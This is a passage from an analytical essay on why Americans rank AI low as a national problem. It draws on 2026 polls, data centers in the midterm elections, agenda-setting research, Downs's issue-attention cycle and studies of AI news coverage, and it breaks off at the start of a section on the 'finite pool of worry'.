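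Those last figures suggest that AI ranks low as a voting issue partly because a voter who trusts neither party on AI can't use it to choose between them. The parties were just as evenly matched on the economy, but more people took a side. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), based on a survey from 6 to 12 July, found that 37 percent of Americans agreed more with Democrats on economic policy and 36 percent more with Republicans. That is 73 percent with a side, compared with 44 percent on AI. Voters also wanted candidates to talk about economic issues more than anything else, by a wide margin. The questions about AI and the economy weren't identical, and the cause could run the other way. People may have no side on AI because they haven't thought about it much, or because the parties haven't yet given them clear positions to choose from.

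### How wording moves the figures

Polls on healthcare show how much answers depend on the format of the question. When Gallup asked an open question in September, 3 percent of Americans named healthcare as the most important problem, well behind immigration. In Saad's October report on the midterms, voters judged the importance of particular issues, and healthcare was among the top three, with the economy and the war with Iran. Concern about healthcare is unlikely to have risen that much in the weeks between. Most voters care about it a great deal but seldom think of it first.

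Poll results also depend on how many problems each person names. Answers to Gallup's September poll add up to 133 percent, or about one and a third per person. From 4 to 8 December, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults for the five most important problems. Dana, the invented billing clerk who ranked AI third behind living costs and health care, would probably count toward AI's total in a poll like AP-NORC's but not in Gallup's.

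Pollsters can also supply a list and force a choice. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the biggest of sixteen issues, then the second biggest from the other fifteen. The poll listed the issues in random order because people tend to favour whatever they read first. With this format, respondents can't call everything very important, but the list still prompts them.

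Quinnipiac and AP-NORC both asked about the speed of AI development in September, and Quinnipiac found more support for restraint. It gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, for a total of 77 percent. AP-NORC's figure was lower, at 64 percent, partly because it asked about the present pace of development. Someone can think AI in general is moving at about the right speed and still want companies to hold back the most powerful systems until testers have checked them.

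The question about human survival is also easy to say yes to. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI could potentially be a threat, and a person who puts the chance at 2 percent has good reason to be concerned. The question on safety standards mentions slower development, but that is hardly a drawback to the 53 percent who expect AI to do them more harm than good. Support for the standards would probably be lower if the question mentioned higher prices or falling behind China.

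### Less impressed than the experts, and more pessimistic

The public lags the experts only on some measures. LEAP's public panel expects smaller and slower changes than its experts do, but the public is more pessimistic about whether the changes will be good. In 2024 Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifty-one percent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual data report on the field, describes a similar divide.

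In Pew's survey, 64 percent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over twenty years, compared with 39 percent of experts. The public doubts what AI will achieve but is readier than the experts to believe it will take their jobs. This pessimism doesn't extend to every harm, as LEAP's public panel gave much lower odds of a major AI disaster than the experts did.

These results complicate the claim that the public lags. If the public fully adopted the experts' views, it would expect faster change and a higher chance of disaster, but it would also feel better about AI overall. Falling concern in a poll could therefore mean that people had stopped paying attention or that they had come to agree with the experts.

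### Outside the United States

Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) is the nearest thing to a global version of the open question. Between March and October 2025, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries about their country's biggest problem and sorted the answers into twelve broad categories. The economy came first, and work, governance and safety were the other leading concerns in Gallup's summary, so technology was not near the top worldwide either.

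Americans put politics first, which people did in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Only Taiwan had a significantly higher share naming politics. Complaints about the government also come top in Gallup's monthly American polls.

The global survey ended before the AI incidents and mathematical proofs of 2026. It also had only twelve categories, so a fear of automation might have been counted as a worry about work. The survey still helps explain the American results. Gallup concluded that people's daily experiences and perceptions shape what they call a national problem more than outside indicators do, and in 2025 most people had not yet experienced the larger effects forecast for AI.

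### Data centers, the part of AI that became an election issue

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, are an exception because people can see them. A proposed data center has an address, neighbours and often a local board that can refuse it. In the November 2026 midterm elections, data centers became the part of AI that many Americans considered when they voted.

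CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (6 November 2026) used exit polls to report that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every state with a closely fought Senate race.

CBS News also noted that data centers were not the most crucial issue, so other issues must have been major factors for even more people, and many voters must have counted several at once. As a measure of importance, "a major factor" is closer to Gallup's October question than to its open one. In September's open question, Gallup's energy category got less than half a percent, and data centers had no category of their own.

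In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent chose AI and data centers, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Anyone in Congress who inferred from the 6 percent that voters would ignore data centers was mistaken. But the exit polls don't prove the staff wrong, because an issue can be a major factor for half the electorate without making many voters' top three.

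The issue helped Democrats, since most voters who opposed data centers backed Democratic candidates. Most Republican voters didn't want a new data center in their area either, but their opposition wasn't strong enough to outweigh party loyalty, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The exit polls can't distinguish people who voted Democratic because of the issue from those who would have done so anyway.

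It is also unclear how much of this opposition is about AI. People object to warehouses, quarries and power stations near their homes too, and a voter can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence. In some cases, low expectations of AI could strengthen the opposition. Someone who expects AI mostly to improve customer service has less reason to put up with a data center nearby than someone who expects it to cure cancer by 2035.

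## Agenda-setting: how news coverage makes an issue seem important

People who live near a proposed data center can judge it for themselves, but the changes that insiders forecast haven't happened yet, so most people know of them only from the news or from someone who follows it. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". If Cohen was right, the public may rank AI low among national problems partly because of what journalists have chosen to cover.

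### The Chapel Hill study

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested Cohen's idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not definitely decided how to vote. Undecided voters should be the most open to campaign news, so an effect is easier to find among them but harder to generalise to other voters. Interviewers asked each person to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

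Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected the political coverage in nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four newspapers from nearby cities, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the NBC and CBS evening news. They sorted the stories and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories and separated major stories from minor ones. They counted a television story as major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was among the first three. The correlation between the coverage of the main issues and the voters' judgments was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones.

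McCombs and Shaw simply call these figures correlations, but researchers in this tradition usually compare rankings. They rank the issues by coverage and again by how often voters mention them, then take the difference d between each issue's two ranks. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of issues. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With five issues, swapping two neighbours gives a Σd² of 2 and a correlation of 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. McCombs and Shaw's tables list five main issues, and two unrelated rankings of five issues would have a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4 percent of the time. Their result is probably not luck, but five issues are too few to justify a figure as precise as 0.967.

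They also checked whether voters noticed only the news about their own side. The 45 respondents who leaned toward a candidate had priorities that matched all the news better than the news about their preferred party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that none of this proved the coverage had changed anyone's mind. Voters and editors could both have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw replied that few people see a presidential campaign in person, so voters had to follow it through the news. That is convincing for foreign policy but less so for prices, which people see every time they shop. Editors could also have been following their readers. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely because journalists and audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy, and because none of the nine sources came from Chapel Hill. But with one round of interviews, they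 couldn't tell whether the coverage or the voters' concerns had changed first. They had also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so the people who worried about law and order were not necessarily the ones who had read about it.

Most later studies found the same pattern, but weaker. McCombs reports that the vast majority of comparisons give correlations of 0.5 or more. Across the 1960s, news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question had a correlation of 0.78. A decade of data is stronger evidence than a month of data, but wars and riots could still have driven both the coverage and the answers.

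### Editing the evening news

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) tested whether news coverage could cause the change by controlling which stories people saw. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements in New Haven, Connecticut, paid them $20 each, and told them the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes. On the first day, participants rated the importance of several national problems. Over the next four days, they sat in small groups at Yale and watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had cut some stories and inserted old ones from an archive, so that randomly chosen groups saw different news. A day after the last broadcast, participants rated the problems again.

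| Added coverage | People in group | Stories and total length | Problem's rank among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak US defenses, November 1980 | 13 | 4 stories, 18 minutes | Rose from sixth to second |
| Weak US defenses, February 1981 | 15 | 5 stories, 17 minutes | Rose from sixth to fourth |
| Pollution, February 1981 | 14 | 5 stories, 15 minutes | Rose from fifth to second |
| Inflation, February 1981 | 15 | 8 stories, 21 minutes | No significant effect |

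Viewers who hadn't seen the extra stories kept defense and pollution at about the same rank. Inflation got the most coverage and didn't move, probably because viewers had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average. Extra coverage can make a problem seem much more important when people haven't been thinking about it, and in 2026 that was true of AI for most Americans.

Iyengar and colleagues expected people who remembered more of the stories to change their ratings more, but they found no such relationship. Viewers who listed more objections to the stories changed their ratings less (a correlation of −0.40), and politically knowledgeable viewers objected most. Few people know much about AI research, so most should raise few objections to coverage of it. But anyone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact has a ready objection to a news story that forecasts superintelligence.

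The two experiments involved only 72 people, who were paid to watch the news and didn't represent any particular population. The effect lasted at least a day, but Iyengar and colleagues couldn't say how much longer. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) has since tested the idea in a much larger experiment outside the laboratory. In it, 48 mostly small American outlets let the researchers randomise when they published stories on chosen policy areas. Over the following week, Twitter users posted 13,166 extra messages about those areas, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. That is a rise of about 9 percent over the week, which is large for a few stories in small outlets. The posts don't show whether people ranked those subjects above others, but the random timing rules out the possibility that events drove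 both the stories and the posts.

### When coverage matters most

People notice when food costs more, whether or not the news covers it. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that the media have less influence on such "obtrusive" issues, which people experience directly. Walgrave and colleagues (2009) give inflation as the usual example of an obtrusive issue and foreign policy as the classic unobtrusive one. Zucker found that coverage affected opinion about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about the cost of living, unemployment or crime. The abstract of *Personal Experience Versus Media Coverage* (2017), a study of ten issues in a developing country, reports the same contrast between obtrusive and unobtrusive issues.

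To study the timing of agenda-setting, Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, counted front-page stories in the Toronto Star in each of the six months before four Canadian Gallup polls, held between June 1977 and September 1978. Public concern about inflation had a correlation of 0.998 with the previous month's coverage, but no steady relationship with coverage in earlier months. Concern about national unity, which at the time mainly affected Quebec, had correlations between 0.87 and 0.98 with coverage two to five months earlier. When the researchers combined these two issues with unemployment, the relationship disappeared, so an average over many issues can hide a strong effect on one of them. They acknowledged that four polls are very few, so the results only suggest how long an effect takes to appear.

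Zucker added that the media have more influence when an issue is new to the news. People who have read about something for years already have a view on it.

Agenda-setting also depends on the reader. David Weaver, a communication researcher, studied what is now called the need for orientation, which combines how relevant people think an issue is to them and how uncertain they feel about it. People who think an issue matters but don't understand it will look to the news for guidance, while those who think it irrelevant won't, however little they know. For AI, this could make low expectations last longer. Dana, the invented billing clerk who thinks office automation is more than thirty years away, has little reason to read an article that might change her mind.

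### Which part of an issue people think about

Coverage can also influence which features of an issue come to mind. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, usually called second-level agenda-setting. This brought it close to framing research, which studies how journalists present a subject. Cohen's distinction between what to think and what to think about is harder to make here, because a person who has only read about the noise of data centers is likely to think badly of them.

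In the Chapel Hill data, about 47 percent of the major news items concerned campaign events and who was likely to win, and 37 percent concerned policy issues. A voter could have followed the election closely and come away thinking of it mainly as a contest.

### What to expect for AI

In these terms, AI is only partly obtrusive. Millions of people have used a chatbot, and some live near a data center or have had a call from a cloned voice. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2035 is even less obtrusive than foreign policy, because a distant war is already affecting people somewhere.

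If the theory is right, news coverage should quickly make people aware of a new AI product but have little effect on their opinion of it once they can try it. Opinion about rapid transformation should depend much more on coverage. The total number of AI stories would then be a poor guide to whether people are thinking about transformative AI, because a year of stories about homework and chatbots could make AI familiar without leading anyone to think about what it might do by 2035. Most AI stories also may not describe a problem. The added stories on defense and pollution alleged that something was wrong, but a report on a product launch gives readers no problem to name in a Gallup poll.

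The AI break-ins of summer 2026 were news about a problem, but technology stood at only 1 percent in Gallup's September poll. If AI follows the pattern of national unity in Canada, where public concern correlated most strongly with coverage four months earlier, September was too soon to see the effect. A technology figure still at 1 percent in early 2027, after continued coverage of such incidents, would be better evidence that news alone isn't enough to make an issue seem important.

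### ChatGPT in the Dutch press

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested whether coverage of ChatGPT affected Dutch readers. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven news outlets published between January and October 2023, and surveyed the same panel of adults repeatedly over that period. The analysis covers 1,212 people early in the year and 750 by the autumn. For each person, they multiplied the number of days a week spent with each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had run in the four weeks before the survey, then added up the results. For example, someone who read a paper five days a week when it had run ten articles, and a website two days a week when it had run twenty, would score 50 plus 40, or 90. They then took the logarithm of each score to limit the influence of a few very heavy readers.

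The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 percent in January and February to 88 percent in September and October. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, those with more exposure were more likely to have heard of it by the next survey. With other traits held at their averages, the estimated chance was 45 percent for someone one standard deviation below average exposure and 54 percent for someone one standard deviation above.

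Exposure made no detectable difference to what people thought of ChatGPT. Readers of outlets that wrote about it in stronger or more negative terms didn't expect it to have a larger or worse effect on society. Cohen would have predicted this, and Zucker would have too, because anyone could try ChatGPT themselves.

The evidence for the null result is weaker than the evidence for the finding on awareness. Software scored the tone of each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, and the researchers judged how large an impact an article implied partly by counting strong and weak words, a method they had to invent. The tone of the coverage also changed little over the year, which made any effect harder to detect. Dubèl and colleagues asked people what they thought of ChatGPT, not how important they considered it compared with housing or immigration, so the study tested awareness and opinion but not salience.

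### What newspapers write about AI

Agenda-setting theory predicts that how important forecasts of transformative AI seem to the public depends on how often journalists cover them. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety percent concentrated on the present, and only five articles were solely about the future. Five mentioned mass job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and usually in criticism of hype. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and complaints that it had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand claims for it.

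A reader of those newspapers would have learned to think of AI as a useful but flawed everyday tool, much as Dana does. But all the articles predate ChatGPT, and the number of AI stories in the three papers jumped after its release.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported harms or risks from AI and to sort them by type. Half reported societal risks, including a quarter that reported economic ones such as job losses. A third covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Seven percent, or about 3 percent of all the articles collected, covered existential risks, meaning human extinction or a loss of control over AI. The labels are rough, since a manual check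 of 1,060 summaries found about 15 percent clearly in the wrong category, but existential risk would have to be badly undercounted to approach the coverage of economic harm.

Jobs seem to have become a bigger part of AI coverage after ChatGPT, although the two samples differ too much for a direct comparison. The most extreme forecasts remained a small part of the coverage. That may help explain why so many Americans say they are concerned about AI and human survival when asked, but almost none mention AI unprompted. A poll question can briefly bring a fear to mind, but agenda-setting research suggests that keeping it there takes repeated coverage.

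Newspapers also publish opinion pieces by people who aren't journalists. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 pieces that were really about AI in the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, company staff 15, politicians 14 and non-profit organisations 10, while academics and company staff co-wrote the other four. The number of pieces rose sharply after January 2023. Eleven argued mainly about long-term risk, such as a threat to humanity, and politicians wrote none of those. Nine of the politicians' 14 pieces didn't make any kind of risk a central argument.

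The warnings came from a narrow group even within universities. No computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and one person wrote all four of the pieces by mathematicians. The sample is small and consists of opinion pieces, so it can't show what Swedish reporters covered or what parliament debated. But politicians' silence could matter a good deal in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Swedish voters had followed their party representatives' opinions on computers and robots, not the other way round. If voters still take their cue from parties on technical questions, a few professors writing about extinction will do little to make up for politicians' silence.

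### Fragmented audiences

McCombs and Shaw could list nine sources that gave a town nearly all its political news, which nobody could do now. In 2008 W. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar argued that people increasingly choose outlets that match their existing interests, which could leave traditional media with very little power to set a common agenda.

More recent evidence suggests that news coverage still influences which issues people consider important, though less than it once did. In Swedish research that Bruinsma and colleagues review, issues that got more coverage in traditional news came to seem more important to the public over time, but this effect did not appear for issues low on the media's agenda. Ordinary news stories also produced the extra Twitter posts that King and colleagues measured, long after the audience had fragmented. The Dutch study found that news exposure was associated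 with awareness after controlling for television news, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok. Twitter use also predicted awareness, but YouTube and TikTok use did not.

Audience fragmentation may limit attention to AI forecasts more than attention to AI products. ChatGPT was so widely discussed in 2023 that it reached people who weren't looking for it. Arguments about when AI will automate research are easier to miss, and feeds that rank posts by a user's past clicks will show them mostly to people who already read about AI. A small issue public could become very well informed while most people never see the arguments.

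### Who sets the press's agenda

The public and politicians can also influence the press. Editors watch what readers click on, and politicians give journalists much of their material. The newscast experiments show that coverage can change priorities, but they don't show how often it is the original cause. Bruinsma and colleagues cite British research that found that politicians and national media influence each other, and an American study in which state legislators responded strongly to public opinion.

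Companies have much of the influence over news coverage of AI. Of the 208 articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 quoted somebody from a company or business, 35 quoted a politician or government source, and eight quoted an activist. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, which covers business, may have picked more promising products to write about, so the quotations may not have caused all of the difference.

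The few forecasts of transformation in those articles usually took up a sentence or two and came from people developing the AI in question. Readers have little reason to think about a brief remark in an article about something else, and a fairly good reason to doubt one from someone with something to sell.

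## The issue-attention cycle: how interest rises and fades

Agenda-setting research shows how news coverage can push an issue up the public's list of problems, but it shows little about how long the issue will stay there. American interest in pollution had just surged, much faster than the environment itself had changed, when the economist Anthony Downs (1972) asked in *Up and Down with Ecology* how long that interest would last. He proposed that most major domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, holds the public's attention for a short time and then fades from view while still largely unsolved.

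### The five stages

The cycle begins with the pre-problem stage. Something is badly wrong and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than after the public took an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A series of dramatic events, such as the riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes people aware of the problem. They are alarmed, but also confident that the country can do something effective about it fairly soon. Downs attributes this confidence to a traditional American belief that society can solve any problem without reorganising itself, if it tries hard enough.

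Then people realise that significant progress would take a great deal of money and require large groups to give something up, because the problem partly comes from arrangements that benefit them. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let millions of Americans go where they like.

Intense interest then gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually going through its own alarmed discovery, which draws attention away.

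In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up during the surge almost always survive. As a result, Downs expected such a problem to get more attention and effort on average than one the public had never discovered.

The theory includes a lag, since experts can be alarmed well before the public is. Downs didn't estimate how long the lag lasts, saying only that the stages vary in duration. He also based the theory on problems that the public did eventually discover. Experts have presumably raised many alarms that never caught on, some of them mistaken, so we can't use the theory to estimate how likely the public is to come to share insiders' views on AI.

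AI also differs from Downs's examples, such as poverty, which was already hurting people before the public noticed it. If the insiders are right, AI's effects will be larger when the public notices than when experts first became alarmed.

### Does AI meet Downs's conditions?

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These generally have three features to some degree: most people don't suffer much from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem isn't exciting or no longer is.

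The problems Downs described hurt many people, but usually less than 15 percent of the population. AI fits this for now, since probably far fewer people have lost a job to it than worry about losing one. It might still fit in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Cognitive workers are only part of the population, so the unemployed would probably still be under 15 percent of it, and Downs counted unemployment among the problems of a minority. But mass layoffs would also frighten people who still had jobs. AI could then become part of the economic problems that top Gallup's poll in most months, and public concern about those problems doesn't fade as it does for other issues.

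AI easily meets the condition about benefits, because the companies that build it are a powerful minority and many of the people who worry about it also use it.

The condition about excitement is the one AI does not meet. In Downs's example, public interest in the causes of the riots dropped sharply once the riots were no longer on television every night. AI companies, by contrast, keep supplying new material. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the papers presented AI as a continuing drama among governments, companies, experts and citizens, in which AI's arrival was certain but the outcome was open. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts.

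But an exciting technology can pose problems that people find dull. Each new model makes the news, while a warning about losing control of AI sounds much like last year's unless an event illustrates it.

Data centers come closer to meeting all three conditions. Few people live beside one, AI companies and their customers benefit from it, and a windowless building isn't exciting for long. If Downs was right, opposition to data centers is the part of public concern about AI most likely to surge and then fade, perhaps once people learn what they would give up by blocking them. Higher electricity bills across entire regions would make that less likely, because the problem would then affect most people.

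### Competition for limited space

In Downs's account, interest fades mostly because people learn what a solution would cost and get discouraged or bored. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk put more weight on competition. Their 1988 paper, *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media and legislatures, and each arena has a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can deal with at once.

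Suppose a legislative committee can hold 40 hearings a year, and four of them are about AI. A war and a banking crisis then take up 20. If the committee cuts everything else in proportion, AI drops to two hearings, although no member has lost interest in it.

The arenas also affect one another, so a problem that gets attention in one often grows in the rest. A hearing gives journalists a story, and the story can lead to another hearing. Limited space and the need for fresh drama hold back this growth. Hilgartner and Bosk expected this tension to produce successive waves of problem definitions, as the people promoting a problem find new ways to describe it. AI fits this pattern fairly well, with cheating, fraud, lost jobs, data centers and rogue agents each in turn presented as the problem with it.

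In Geels and Penna's (2015) summary of the model, a few problems have "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Big Think describes the selection as depending on political, cultural and institutional factors, none of which guarantees that the most serious problem gets the most attention. By Gallup's measure, AI is in the middle group at best. The model therefore gives insiders less reason than Downs's model does to think that the public will eventually catch up.

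### How well the cycle fits other issues

Downs relied on his own impressions and didn't measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the US federal government. They coded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Such changes usually need a law or something similar, so they indicate official attention.

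Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, for example, and welfare and transportation in the 1960s. Downs's own subject, the environment, had 11 changes in the 1960s and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982, which fits a surge. The records end in mid-1982, so they can't show whether a decline followed.

Peters and Hogwood also reported that activity was on average 66 percent higher after a peak than before it, which would support Downs's view of the post-problem stage. But their "1930s" start in 1933 and their "1970s" run to mid-1982, so the decades differ in length. Converting their counts to changes per year gives a more mixed result for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

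| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. Defense rose most, and the Cold War is a more likely explanation than any lasting effect of an attention cycle.

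Peters and Hogwood compared government activity with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls that asked the most-important-problem question. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the next decade in four, and earlier only in welfare. This suggests that officials usually respond to public concern rather than run far ahead of it. But a decade is a very coarse unit, and a problem that rose and faded within three years would look the same in these data as one that held attention for eight. The study also didn't measure enthusiasm or awareness of costs, so it tests whether attention peaks but not whether it passes through Downs's stages.

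Some issues don't follow the sequence. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that the Second World War could not fade from attention as people got bored. Attention to natural resources peaked in the 1930s and again in the 1970s. Critics have since argued that Downs proposed too many stages and underestimated how much new institutions can sustain attention. According to the blog post *a linear approach to issue attention* (2013), the political scientists Kersh and Morone think attention can build steadily until the government acts on a large scale, as it did on tobacco and vaccines. In their account, pressure builds through steps such as research showing the danger, campaigns against the industry and finally a mass movement.

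Public interest in an issue can also stay low. Nisbet and Huge (2006) studied 25 years of plant biotechnology coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post to explain why the subject had caused so much less controversy in the United States than in other countries. Genetically modified crops are a useful precedent for AI because they were also a new technology whose critics warned mainly about future harm.

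Even where the cycle fits, support can last after interest fades. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely dropped off the list of "biggest" problems people named unprompted, while support for protecting the environment had lasted. Few people name the environment in Gallup's poll even now, but that doesn't mean Americans want to abolish the Clean Air Act.

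### One cycle, repeated spikes or a steady climb?

News coverage of AI began rising steeply between about 2014 and 2016, and one study of leading English-language outlets found that it fell after 2018. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), who cite this earlier research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, measured the next surge using 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and were published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

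The abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the article counts in the paper rose by a factor of about 6.4, from an average of 132 a month to 842. The lower figure is safer because those two averages account for almost exactly the total number of articles. Even that may be too high, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages.

The share of articles with language about danger or risk also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because there were far more articles, the number with such language went from about 50 a month to about 377. Two people read samples of sentences with that language, 200 from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other put the shares at 31 and 67.5 percent.

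Forecasts of transformation didn't gain attention in the same way. Articles mentioning AGI made up about 1.9 percent of the total both before and after the launch. Their number rose from 15 to 100, but 100 articles on 18 sites over six months is less than one per site per month.

The trigger also differed from those Downs described, such as riots, which alerted people to a problem. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a media event, carefully staged to attract public attention. The launch gave people a product to try, and the worries came afterwards.

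After the launch, coverage came in bursts. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, collected 24,827 articles about large language models published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. They found spikes that coincided with major AI developments and policy discussions. About an eighth of the articles (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mostly distribute company announcements, so some of the spikes may partly reflect increased self-promotion by companies.

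Both counts end in 2023, and later evidence is about the pattern and tone of coverage, not its volume. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* describes AI news in 2026 as still following announcements, and quotes journalism professor Marisa Porto on the lack of follow-up reporting about whether products worked. In the same article, researcher Felix Simon describes a "hype cycle" in which wild expectations lead to utopian and dystopian stories, then to more careful ones, before interest cools. The consulting firm Gartner uses the same name for a five-stage model that ends with a technology in ordinary use. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, note that some technologies never reach the later stages.

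Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports that the media-analysis firm CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles from July to September 2026 and found more fear than excitement for the first time, by 38 to 32 percent. The AI break-ins and the Navier–Stokes proof happened that quarter, so journalists had reasons for both fear and excitement.

The record looks most like repeated spikes, with at least one big step up in 2022 and 2023, which fits Hilgartner and Bosk's waves better than a single cycle. Attention may have climbed steadily since 2023, but neither count runs late enough to show it.

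Public opinion hasn't followed the cycle either. Answers to Gallup's open question suggest that AI is still in the pre-problem stage, but when pollsters ask about AI directly, people express alarm without the enthusiasm the cycle predicts. People who distrust both AI companies and the political parties don't sound confident of a quick solution, and newspapers that present AI as inevitable probably don't help. Most respondents told Quinnipiac they would accept slower development for the sake of safety standards, which means many have at least considered one cost of a solution before AI has become a priority for them.

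### What would count against the cycle

The pre-problem stage has no time limit, so testing the cycle requires a deadline, as does testing the claim that the public lags. If technology were still under 2 percent in 2032, after several serious AI incidents and years of heavy coverage, it would be more reasonable to regard AI as one of the many problems that never gain wide public attention.

The opposite result would be a lasting rise. For example, 10 percent of Americans might name AI in 2029 and a similar share in 2034, with the problem still unsolved. That would resemble Kersh and Morone's steady build-up, or concern about the economy, which persists because the economy affects nearly everyone. The insiders' forecasts also imply a lasting rise if AI's effects are mostly bad for ordinary people.

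If AI rises in the polls and then falls, the order of events would help to show why. On Downs's account, people would lose interest after learning the drawbacks of controlling AI. Pollsters could test this by repeating a question like Quinnipiac's with more specific drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower medical research, and comparing the answers with Gallup's figures on mentions of AI. A drop in support for controlling AI followed by a drop in mentions would favour Downs's explanation. If mentions fell while support held steady, and a war or recession had just taken over the news, competition for news space would be the better explanation.

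## The finite pool of worry: do risks crowd each other out?

Issues compete for hearings and front pages because both are limited, and some psychologists think worry is limited too. Their hypothesis, called the finite pool of worry, is that a person who becomes more worried about one risk becomes less worried about others. If they are right, Americans may rank AI low partly because they are already worried about prices and war. Warnings that AI could end humanity might also make people care less about fraud and job losses.

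### From bad news to global warming

The idea goes back to *Preferences for Separating and Combining Events* (Linville and Fischer, 1991), a study of how people like to time good and bad events. People generally preferred to spread such events out, and Linville and Fischer explained this by proposing that emotional resources are limited but recover with time. If so, someone with no worry to spare during a war could have some again a few months later. The study was about events in a person's own life, not public issues.

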